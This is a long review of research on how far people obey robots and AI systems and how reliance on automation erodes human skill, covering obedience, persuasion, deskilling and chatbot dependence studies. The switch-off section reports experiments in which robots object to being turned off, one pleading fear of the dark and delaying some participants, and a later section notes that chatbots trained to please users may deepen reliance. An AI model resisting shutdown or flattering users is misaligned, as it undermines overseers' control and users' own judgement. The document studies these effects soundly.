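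In a later replication, the gap in obedience between humanoid and human was smaller. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 per cent of people obeyed a robot and 75 per cent a person. The robot, a wheeled humanoid called Pepper, prompted people when they paused for more than ten seconds. According to SWPS University in Poland, where the researchers work, people under the robot renamed 224 files on average, against 355 under the human, a proportionally larger gap than the one in obedience. They also averaged 82 seconds per file, against 23 under the human. That is a bigger difference than the drop in output would suggest, so a few very slow workers may have raised the average.

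*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021) measured how long a coach could keep people practising after they wanted to stop. Participants learned to find hostile vehicles in blurred radar images and could ask to move on to a test when they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, and the fifth request ended the session. There was no test, and the researchers invented the on-screen practice scores to look just good enough to pass.

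Sixty civilians kept going for an average of 21.5 minutes after first asking to stop when a human coached them, and for a little under 10 minutes when the coach was a Nao robot or a modified Roomba robot vacuum. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 91 United States Air Force Academy cadets, expecting that people trained to follow orders might comply more. The cadets continued for 27.6 minutes with a human and for 8 to 11 minutes with the robots. Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall, kept people going no longer than the small robots did. Although people gave up sooner with the robots, they worked about as carefully as they did for the human.

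### Orders to hurt someone

A boring task is a mild test of obedience, because nobody suffers if the participant obeys. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, returned to electric shocks. Their reduced procedure stopped at the tenth button, labelled 150 volts, because current ethical rules allow no more. Twenty people took instructions from a professor and twenty from a humanoid robot. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and both of those who defied the robot stopped at button 8.

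The researchers conclude that it made no difference who gave the instructions. With 20 people per group, however, each person counts for five percentage points, and the uncertainty is considerable. A common formula for the 95 per cent confidence interval of a proportion, Wilson's, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from 70 to 97 per cent. Combining the two groups' intervals gives a range of about 21 percentage points in either direction for the difference between robot and professor.

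If 18 of 20 people obey the professor, a standard exact test gives a significant difference only if 11 or fewer of 20 obey the robot. The experiment could therefore have missed a drop from 90 to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true drop from 90 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 60 people in each group, and for a drop from 90 to 80 per cent they would need about 200.

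The short scale may also make the task too easy to reveal whether a robot has less authority than a person. The Psychologist reported that about 90 per cent of participants obeyed a human experimenter in an earlier Polish experiment with the same reduced procedure. The robot experiment had no third group that received the same instructions without anyone insisting on them. It shows that most people will go a fairly long way towards hurting a stranger when a robot gives the instructions, but it cannot show that a robot has as much authority as a professor.

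Experiments with embarrassing instructions have also found little difference between obedience to humans and to machines. Isabelle Menne had a Nao or a human tell people to do eight odd or shameful things, such as tearing a page out of a book. According to Schneeberger and colleagues, 77 per cent did everything the human asked and 76 per cent did everything the robot asked. In their own experiment, they gave 60 women 18 tasks, including singing, galloping like a horse and throwing a coffee cup on the floor. The instructor, who appeared by video, was either a woman or an animated female character. The participants obeyed both about equally and felt similar stress and shame.

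| Researchers | Task | Obeyed the human throughout | Obeyed the robot throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files for 80 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | 75% | 63% |
| Menne | Eight embarrassing tasks | 77% | 76% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Ten shock buttons | 90% | 90% |

The gap is widest where the machine has to keep people at a task for a long time. A plausible explanation is that someone who renames files for an hour has time to notice that a small plastic robot can do nothing if they leave, while someone pressing shock buttons moves quickly through steps that are each only slightly worse than the last. But the experiments also differ in country, decade and robot, and nobody has varied the length of the task while keeping the rest the same.

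### Following a robot against other evidence

People can also follow a machine because they think it knows something. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues published an experiment in which a robot guided people out of a staged fire emergency. Science in Poland reports that most people followed the robot's directions even when it directed them to a dark room with no visible exit. The same robot had guided some of them badly only minutes earlier.

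The participants may have had sensible reasons to follow the robot. A person in a smoky, unfamiliar corridor may assume that whoever runs the building put the guide there and programmed it with the way out. Some may also have suspected a drill. But if the fire had been real and the robot had failed, following it would have put them in danger, and they could have left by the door they came in through.

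Adults seem less likely to follow robots when they can see the right answer for themselves. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) used a classic conformity test, in which people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer, but had small Nao robots give the wrong answers. According to Bielefeld University, children aged seven to nine gave in to the robots but adults did not, though other humans would have influenced the adults in the same situation. Vollmer doesn't know which features of the robots explain the result, but says the adults may have resisted because the robots were small.

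This result counts against a strong version of the media equation, in which people automatically apply all social rules to machines. If that version were right, the adults should have conformed to a group of robots as they do to a group of people. The result is consistent with a weaker version, in which only some social habits carry over to machines. Participants also needed the robot's information more in the evacuation than in the line test. An adult can compare two lines without help but may not know where the nearest exit is.

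A robot's encouragement can also change how much risk people take. Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues (2021) had students inflate a balloon on a screen, earning money with each pump but losing it if the balloon burst. Students encouraged by a Pepper robot pumped more than those who played alone or beside a robot that did not encourage them. No comparison group was encouraged by a human, so the experiment cannot show whether a robot is more or less effective than a friend. A recorded voice might also have worked just as well.

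### Switching off a robot that objects

Turning a robot off is a very direct form of control over it, and several researchers have tested whether people will do it. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes the earliest of these experiments, by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007). People played the game Mastermind with iCat, a robot with a cat's face, and then had to switch it off, believing that this would erase its memories and personality. All of them did so, but they hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had behaved intelligently and agreeably during the game.

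In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 participants hold either a sociable or a machinelike conversation with a robot, which then either objected aloud to being switched off or stayed silent. More people left it on when it objected, and according to Őrsi and colleagues, about a third of those who heard the objection did so. However, the experimenter had told participants only that they could switch the robot off if they liked, so leaving it on broke no instruction.

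Őrsi and colleagues removed that ambiguity by telling 106 students at the outset to turn off a Nao robot once they had finished a task with it. When a student reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Seventy-one students switched it off and 35 did not. The researchers count those 35 as having complied with the robot against a human instruction.

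The procedure supports a milder reading. Some of the 35 said they did not know what to do and turned to the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room. The experimenter assured them that switching the robot off would not harm it, and they then switched it off. Every student therefore ended up following the human. The robot's sentence delayed a third of them and led them to check with a person, which might be a sensible reaction when a machine does something unexpected. Some who held off may have felt sorry for the robot, and others may have worried about damaging an expensive machine.

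Students took about twenty seconds on average to decide, which is still a long time if a robot is about to hurt someone. Those who had been in charge of the robot during the task decided to switch it off faster than those who had worked with it as equals, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how many switched it off.

### When a robot's manner costs it influence

In 2021, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto tested whether a robot is more persuasive as an authority or as a helper. Thirty-two volunteers did memory tasks and similar exercises with a Pepper robot, which acted as the experimenter in charge for some and as a helper for others. Pepper offered money for correct answers in one round and took money away for wrong answers in another. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports that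 people were generally less willing to be persuaded by Pepper as an authority than as a helper.

Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it. The aversion seemed strongest among men, though a sample of 32 people is too small to say much about subgroups. In French and Raven's terms, an experimenter cannot give a robot legitimate power just by putting it in charge.

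Firmness sometimes works, as the harsh fitness coach in Hou and colleagues' review showed. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Siddharth Agrawal and Mary-Anne Williams used a large two-armed robot as a guard at a building's exit. It gave instructions with gestures and changes in its tone of voice, and about 60 per cent of people complied. The people who complied thought the robot was less aggressive than the others did. They may have obeyed because it seemed less threatening to them, or they may have judged it more kindly because they had just done what it asked.

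A robot can also lose influence by making mistakes, even when its manner is lively. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, August 2026) describes a study of 50 people who talked and made joint decisions with a Pepper robot. Sometimes the robot gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It nodded, gestured and made eye contact with some participants but stayed still with others. The researchers measured trust, the robot's influence on decisions, brain activity and levels of oxytocin, a hormone popularly thought to promote affection.

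The robot's errors reduced people's trust in it and its influence on them, whether it was expressive or motionless. When the expressive robot broke the rules of conversation, people's oxytocin rose, and those with higher levels trusted it less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues infer that the rise in oxytocin reflected suspicion, but the correlation doesn't show that oxytocin caused it. The behavioural result matters more than the hormone for the question of control, because people stopped following a robot that gave poor advice even when its gestures were engaging.

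People may also give control to a robot that is competent without being charming. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) examined who should assign jobs in a manufacturing team. An autonomous robot could assign them better than a human worker could, and people preferred to let the robot decide. In the experiments by Haring and colleagues, by contrast, several participants complained that their coach's feedback had not helped them learn. The researchers think this may have weakened the robots' authority, while social pressure made up for it when the coach was human.

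### Whether people obey the robot or the experimenter

A researcher is responsible for the robot in nearly all of these experiments, so participants who obey the robot may really be obeying the person who invited them, explained the task and will collect the data. If so, the experiments have measured the researcher's authority, exercised through the robot.

Some of the Manitoba results also suggest that participants may have been obeying a person through the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may deflect authority from the robot to a person. Someone in the next room was controlling the robot's speech and gestures, and some participants noticed. According to Vice, 76 per cent considered the robot a legitimate authority, though they found it hard to explain why. When the robot said it was notifying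 the lead researcher that the experiment was over, several people seemed nervous or guilty, and one, afraid of disappointing him, begged it not to tell him. The computer server's 50 per cent result also fits, since a machine doesn't need arms or a face to pass on a person's wishes.

Research on human obedience makes the objection more plausible. In a Milgram procedure with 40 people in each of four conditions, Doliński found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was physically present. Milgram had noticed that his subjects dreaded seeming rude if they stopped in front of the experimenter.

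The evidence on the other side comes from settings where the human was less prominent. In the radar experiments, the experimenter left the room, the robots ran on their own program, and participants did not know that anyone was watching. They still practised about ten minutes longer than they had wanted. But the experimenter had introduced the coach and set the goal, and Haring and colleagues call the experimenter the "true" authority and the robot's authority delegated. At the building exit, no experimenter had explained the guard to passers-by, though they could assume that the building's owner had approved it. In the switch-off experiment, where the human's and robot's instructions openly conflicted, the human prevailed every time. But that robot pleaded, and people might respond differently to an order.

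An experiment could independently vary the source of the prods and what participants know about the researcher's wishes, to separate the influence of each. The prods could come from a person, a humanoid, a loudspeaker or text on a screen. The researcher could tell one group to continue for as long as they are prodded, and tell another that 100 files are enough and any more would be useless. The second group would still be prodded to do more. Participants would also need to believe that no one would learn when they stopped, and that stopping would not affect their payment.

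If people are obeying the researcher, obedience should fall sharply in the second group, and people in both groups should obey the humanoid no more than the loudspeaker. If the robot has authority of its own, a substantial share of people should keep renaming useless files for the humanoid, and fewer should do so for the text. About 50 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in obedience from 46 to 20 per cent. Comparing the humanoid with the loudspeaker would take many more people, because that difference is likely to be smaller.

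The objection weakens the claim that robots themselves have authority, but obeying them can still cause harm. Outside the laboratory, too, someone is usually responsible for the robot, such as an employer, a care agency or a manufacturer. If people obey a machine because they assume that a responsible person wants them to, whoever programs it can use that person's authority, and they may never find out who programmed it.

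### Persuasion without a body

The machines in all these experiments use fairly simple speech, often from a script or a hidden operator, whereas present AI systems can argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, none of them with robots. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

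The AI shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had prepared for about eight hours on average, and could win up to 1,000 pounds. After they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at key moments in their own conversations, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment on real donations to Save the Children, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

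Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it provided. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

It is therefore hard to predict how such a system would do inside a humanoid. At 150 words a minute, a robot would need about two minutes to say 294 words, and few listeners would let it speak that long without interrupting. A human rival also talks faster than he types, but the robot could still choose its facts faster than he could. The experiments measured influence, in the form of changes of opinion and gifts of money. They did not examine whether someone who has lost an argument to a machine will also follow its orders.

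### What human likeness adds

Haring and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people complied with robots that looked more or less human. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rates how humanlike a robot looks by features such as skin, hands and eyes, their modified Roomba scored 0.37, Baxter 27.3 and Nao 45.9. The Nao and the Roomba spoke with the same synthetic voice, and perhaps the voice matters more than the body. Geiskkovitch and colleagues had also found no effect of the body, using other machines and another task.

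Physical presence, as distinct from human appearance, may increase obedience slightly. After first asking to stop, civilians practised for 15.6 minutes when the coach was in the room and 11.7 minutes when it appeared by live video. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the comparison included the human coaches.

In some experiments with AI agents that have no robot body, the more humanlike agents had less influence on people. Georgia Tech describes four experiments by its researcher Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answer. In the next, on moral judgements, participants liked the humanlike voice better but listened more to the robotic one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, a tendency to consider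 machines more objective than people, so an agent that seems human may lose that advantage.

A machine's likeness to a human most clearly affects how people feel. Schneeberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to undress and take their temperature rectally for a supposed health examination. They were more ashamed with a humanoid machine in the room than with a plain box. In the switch-off experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people liked the robot less after a machinelike conversation and found it less stressful to decide whether to switch it off. But they hesitated longest when the machinelike robot objected, so a sociable manner does not explain their hesitation.

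None of the robots in the radar experiments looked much like a person. Haring and colleagues suggest testing androids such as Sophia and Geminoid, which score 62 and 92.6 on the scale of human likeness. Alexander Aroyo and colleagues had already used a robot that resembled a famous person to give people immoral instructions. Most participants hesitated and then obeyed, according to Őrsi and colleagues. A test of how much the robot's face contributed to their obedience would need a less humanlike robot to give the same instructions.

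## How people come to depend on automation, 1983 to 2026

People in the obedience experiments spent only about an hour with a machine. Someone who works beside one for years may become unable to manage without it, even if they never take an order from it. Psychologists described how this happens in factories and cockpits decades before companies offered humanoids for sale.

### The operator who keeps only the hardest work

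Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines process plants in which a computer keeps conditions steady while a human operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Designers may automate such plants because they think operators are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so they leave the rest, including emergencies, to the same operators.

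The operator is then worse prepared for an emergency than before. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing around its target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. He also takes over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. If the output swings, he cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own adjustments.

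Operators also lose knowledge of a plant when they rarely control it themselves, because people recall most easily what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. She also mentioned a concern that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the time, using skills that their successors would have no chance to learn.

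Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connects this with the value people place on their skill. Without that skill, she writes, monitoring is very boring but very responsible work.

How much the lost skill matters depends on what happens when the machine stops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown, and nobody has to take over. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Some nuclear reactor failures develop within seconds, too fast for any operator, so engineers must provide a reliable automatic response. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that they should not build the plant.

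### Why people stop checking a reliable machine

People are bad at watching machines. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happened on it. An alarm can signal a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

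Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named three problems in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who remain. Overtrust, which led people to follow a robot into a dark room during the staged fire, is a cause of misuse.

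In this research, complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts are as prone to it as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They similarly concluded that training and instructions did not prevent people from following a machine's wrong advice or missing what the machine had missed.

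More recent medical studies suggest the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even physicians trained in AI literacy followed wrong advice. The review cautions that this evidence comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

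Checking a machine's work less often can be sensible. If a machine makes one mistake in 10,000 jobs and each check takes a minute, a person would spend about 167 hours checking for every mistake caught. That would be absurd for folded towels but might be worthwhile for doses of a dangerous drug. But someone who has stopped checking cannot notice when the error rate goes up.

### From less checking to no fallback

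Put together, these findings suggest how dependence could grow:

1. The machine works reliably, so people check it less and seldom do the job themselves.
2. Without practice, they become slower and make more mistakes.
3. Taking over from the machine therefore costs more, so people avoid it.
4. They delegate more of the work, including cases they used to keep for themselves.
5. Managers see that nobody takes over any more and cut the staff, training and tools that taking over would require.
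6. No fallback remains, meaning no tested way to get the job done if the machine stops or its supplier withdraws it.

Bainbridge and the complacency research support the first three steps. The later steps are a reasonable guess about how people and firms respond to costs. The process can also stall when a machine is mediocre, because, as Bainbridge observed, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience and stay competent. She thought the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "enfeeblement" for a similar process in which humanity comes to depend on AI for thinking it used to do itself.

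People can lose the ability to do without a machine in several ways. In a care home where robots lift residents out of bed, for example, a nurse who no longer knows how to lift someone safely has lost a skill. A nurse who still knows how, but waits for the robot's assessment before deciding whether a resident is fit to get up, has lost the habit of judging for herself. If the home has sold its hoists and halved the night shift, it has lost organisational capacity, however skilled the remaining nurses are. If the robots were removed, the habit might return within days and the skill after some practice, but recruiting night staff could take months. Each loss makes the alternatives to the robot harder to use, which is how Emerson defined growing dependence.

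### A worked example of fading skill

The following rate is invented. Suppose a job takes a skilled person 10 hours, an unused skill falls by 5 per cent a month, and the time needed is inversely proportional to the skill that remains. After m months without practice, the job takes

T(m) = 10 / 0.95^m hours.

Suppose also that a robot can do the job once a month if the person spends 2 hours supervising it, and that the robot never improves.

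| Months without practice | Skill left | Hours to do the job by hand | Hours saved by using the robot that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 74% | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 54% | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 29% | 34.2 | 32.2 |

The robot seems to save four times as much work after two years as it did at the start, although the person has changed and the robot has not. Skipping the first month of practice saves 8 hours and adds about half an hour to any later takeover, while skipping the twenty-fourth month saves more than 30 hours and adds 1.7 hours. Someone who compares practicing with using the robot each month will choose the robot every time.

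Suppose that when the robot breaks down, a person has to finish the job within 15 hours. After seven months without practice, the person can still do it in 14.3 hours, but after eight months it takes 15.1 hours, which is too long. The monthly comparison does not show when the person stops being able to take over in time.

By the same figures, practice can also be a waste of time. Doing the job by hand every month takes 8 extra hours a month, or 192 over two years, and prevents a 24-hour delay in a single breakdown. If the job can wait, the person is right to let the skill lapse. If the 15-hour limit is real, practising twice a year would be enough, provided that one session fully restores the skill.

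Real skills are unlikely to decline along such a smooth curve. The rate of loss probably depends on the task and the person, and someone who goes back to a job gets faster again. In some cases there may be no loss.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

The most direct recent evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months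 after.

Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

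Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide alone. If so, they lost the habit of searching for themselves more than the skill, since such doctors are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like.

The researchers could not rule out other causes of the drop, because they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might be responsible. The mix of patients also changed, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they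 had initially been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

A further reason for doubt is that on days with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had the AI. If the doctors had merely become careless without the machine, then with it on they should have done at least as well as before. The shortfall could be due to chance or a weak AI system, but it would also fit a change in patients or working conditions that affected days both with and without AI.

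*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before they had it.

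The Norwegian result weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still consistent with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues also averaged over all the examinations after the AI was removed, so they could have missed a short dip followed by recovery. The two studies used different AI systems, and Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps instead of adenomas. It remains unclear from these studies whether experts lose any skill.

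### Learners who let the machine do the work

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in high-school mathematics. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with neither. Both chatbots helped students solve the practice problems. On a later test without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without a chatbot, while the version with hints largely prevented this harm. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) concludes from this that what students learn depends more on how such a tool is designed than on whether they use it. The classroom test could not show how the students would fare years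 later.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in 52 programmers with at least a year's experience. They gave everyone two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could also ask a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise a machine that writes code. The likely reason is that people learn from their own mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

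How people used the assistant seemed to make a big difference to their scores. Four people who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. But the groups were tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more interested in the subject.

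The whole session took about an hour and provides no evidence about programmers who already know their tools, a point made by Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted in InfoQ (2026). InfoQ also describes a ten-week study of 32 students at the University of Maribor. Students who relied more on AI to write and debug code got lower final grades, while asking for explanations had no significant negative effect. This was a correlation, and weaker students may already have needed more help.

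Other evidence is more reassuring. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) mentions an earlier study of 69 people aged 10 to 17, in which a code generator did not harm learning. In a survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they stepped through their code less, had less control over its design and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do, but they reported practically no change in solving hard problems independently. These are self-reports, however, and people may not notice that a skill they no longer use is fading.

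### Leaving judgement to a chatbot

People can also delegate decisions about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act in ways that do not fit their values. In some, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's words unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages were not really theirs.

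Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trains its chatbot to please people in the short term could encourage them to rely on it more.

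The study is limited as evidence of dependence. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether a person's habit of deciding weakened over months. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or did next. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and another Claude model classified the conversations, though it usually agreed closely with human raters. Risky conversations became more common in the feedback users had submitted over the preceding year, but the researchers do not know why, and different people may have started sending feedback.

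People can ask for advice without losing their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues note that patients reasonably defer to doctors and children to parents. Relying on advice becomes a loss of judgement when people act against their own values or can no longer tell what those values are. Emotional attachment to a machine may make this more likely.

### What carries over to humanoid robots

None of these studies involved a humanoid. They measured how well people spot polyps, answer questions or run their own lives, whereas a home robot mostly does physical work. Bainbridge's argument applies best to home robots because she wrote about manual skill and timing as well as knowledge. A carer who has not lifted anyone for a year may well be clumsy at it, but folding towels takes so little skill that there is not much to lose.

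Mistakes in housework are also easier to see. Anyone can notice a shirt on the floor, but an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of it. Complacency should therefore matter less with laundry than with tasks whose mistakes show up late, such as sorting tablets into a weekly box.

The learning experiments are most relevant to newcomers. A care worker whose first job is in a home with lifting robots might be like the programmers who let the assistant write everything, and would have no earlier skill to fall back on. This would need to be tested with carers, since physical technique may be easier or harder to pick up later than programming.

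In the plants Bainbridge described, the operator on site still handled the hardest cases. But when the home robot NEO gets stuck, 1X's remote operators step in, so they get the practice instead of the household. This spares an old woman emergencies she could not handle, but it leaves her even less able to manage without 1X.

### When a lost skill matters

People have always given up skills, and most of those skills are no loss. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as a loss of power over one's life when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. A washing machine is an even clearer case. If it breaks, the owner can buy another from a competing maker, use a launderette or wait a week. People can also tell whether sheets are clean without knowing how to scrub them.

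The objection fails where people need the skill to take over from the machine or to judge its work. A ship in mid-ocean that loses its satellite signal needs another way to find its position, whether a second system or an officer with a sextant. Bainbridge's pilots cannot stop in flight to wait for a technician. A programmer who cannot find errors cannot tell whether the AI's code is fit to use, even if the AI never breaks down.

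A real loss of skill is sometimes worth accepting. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre (2025) imagines two sides of the argument about colonoscopy. One is that the loss doesn't matter if doctors find more cancer with AI, and the other is that a biased AI without supervision could make its mistakes on a massive scale. The potential benefits of AI in medicine are substantial. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, cancer detection in breast screening rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women while the image-reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

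If using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, a hospital gains overall only if it uses AI often enough. For a rough calculation, suppose the whole Polish drop was deskilling, so that doctors without AI now find adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients instead of 28.4. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If that gain is added to the doctors' old rate, they reach 36.5 per cent with AI, and the hospital finds more adenomas than before if it uses AI in more than 43 per cent of examinations. If the gain is added to the lower rate, they reach only 30.5 per cent, and the hospital has to use AI in more than 74 per cent. The Polish centres actually recorded 25.3 per cent with AI, and at that rate the hospital would find fewer adenomas than before however often it used AI.

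A hospital that uses AI in every examination might therefore find more disease than ever, but its doctors might do badly when the AI fails. The hospital can then postpone a routine examination, but a disabled person who relies on a robot to get out of bed needs a replacement the same morning if it fails.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If that was impractical, she wanted them to practise on simulators. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She gave reasons for these proposals but did not test them.

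The Polish centres provide a partial, unplanned test of whether regular practice without the machine preserves skill. After the AI arrived, 47 per cent of colonoscopies were still done without it, so the doctors had far more regular practice than Bainbridge asked for. If deskilling caused the drop in detection, that practice was not enough to prevent it, perhaps because the doctors did not learn what they had missed. Bainbridge stressed that knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback. A clinic could provide feedback by having a second person, or the AI, review the recordings afterwards. The Norwegian results are more encouraging because detection was close to its original level after the AI had gone, but without a comparison group it is unclear whether practice was the reason.

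The evidence favours changing how learners use AI. In Bastani's study, hints put students' learning at less risk than answers did. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, programmers who asked for explanations along with their code also did well on the quiz, though only three people worked that way. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an exercise in which students had to find and fix faults that an AI had deliberately put in code. Students said they practised reading, tracing and fixing programs, and one said the exercise had made them rely more on their own skills, though these are students' impressions of what they learned.

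Deliberate errors would be a riskier remedy in a working plant or a home. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Owners would probably return a robot that made occasional mistakes on purpose to keep them attentive.

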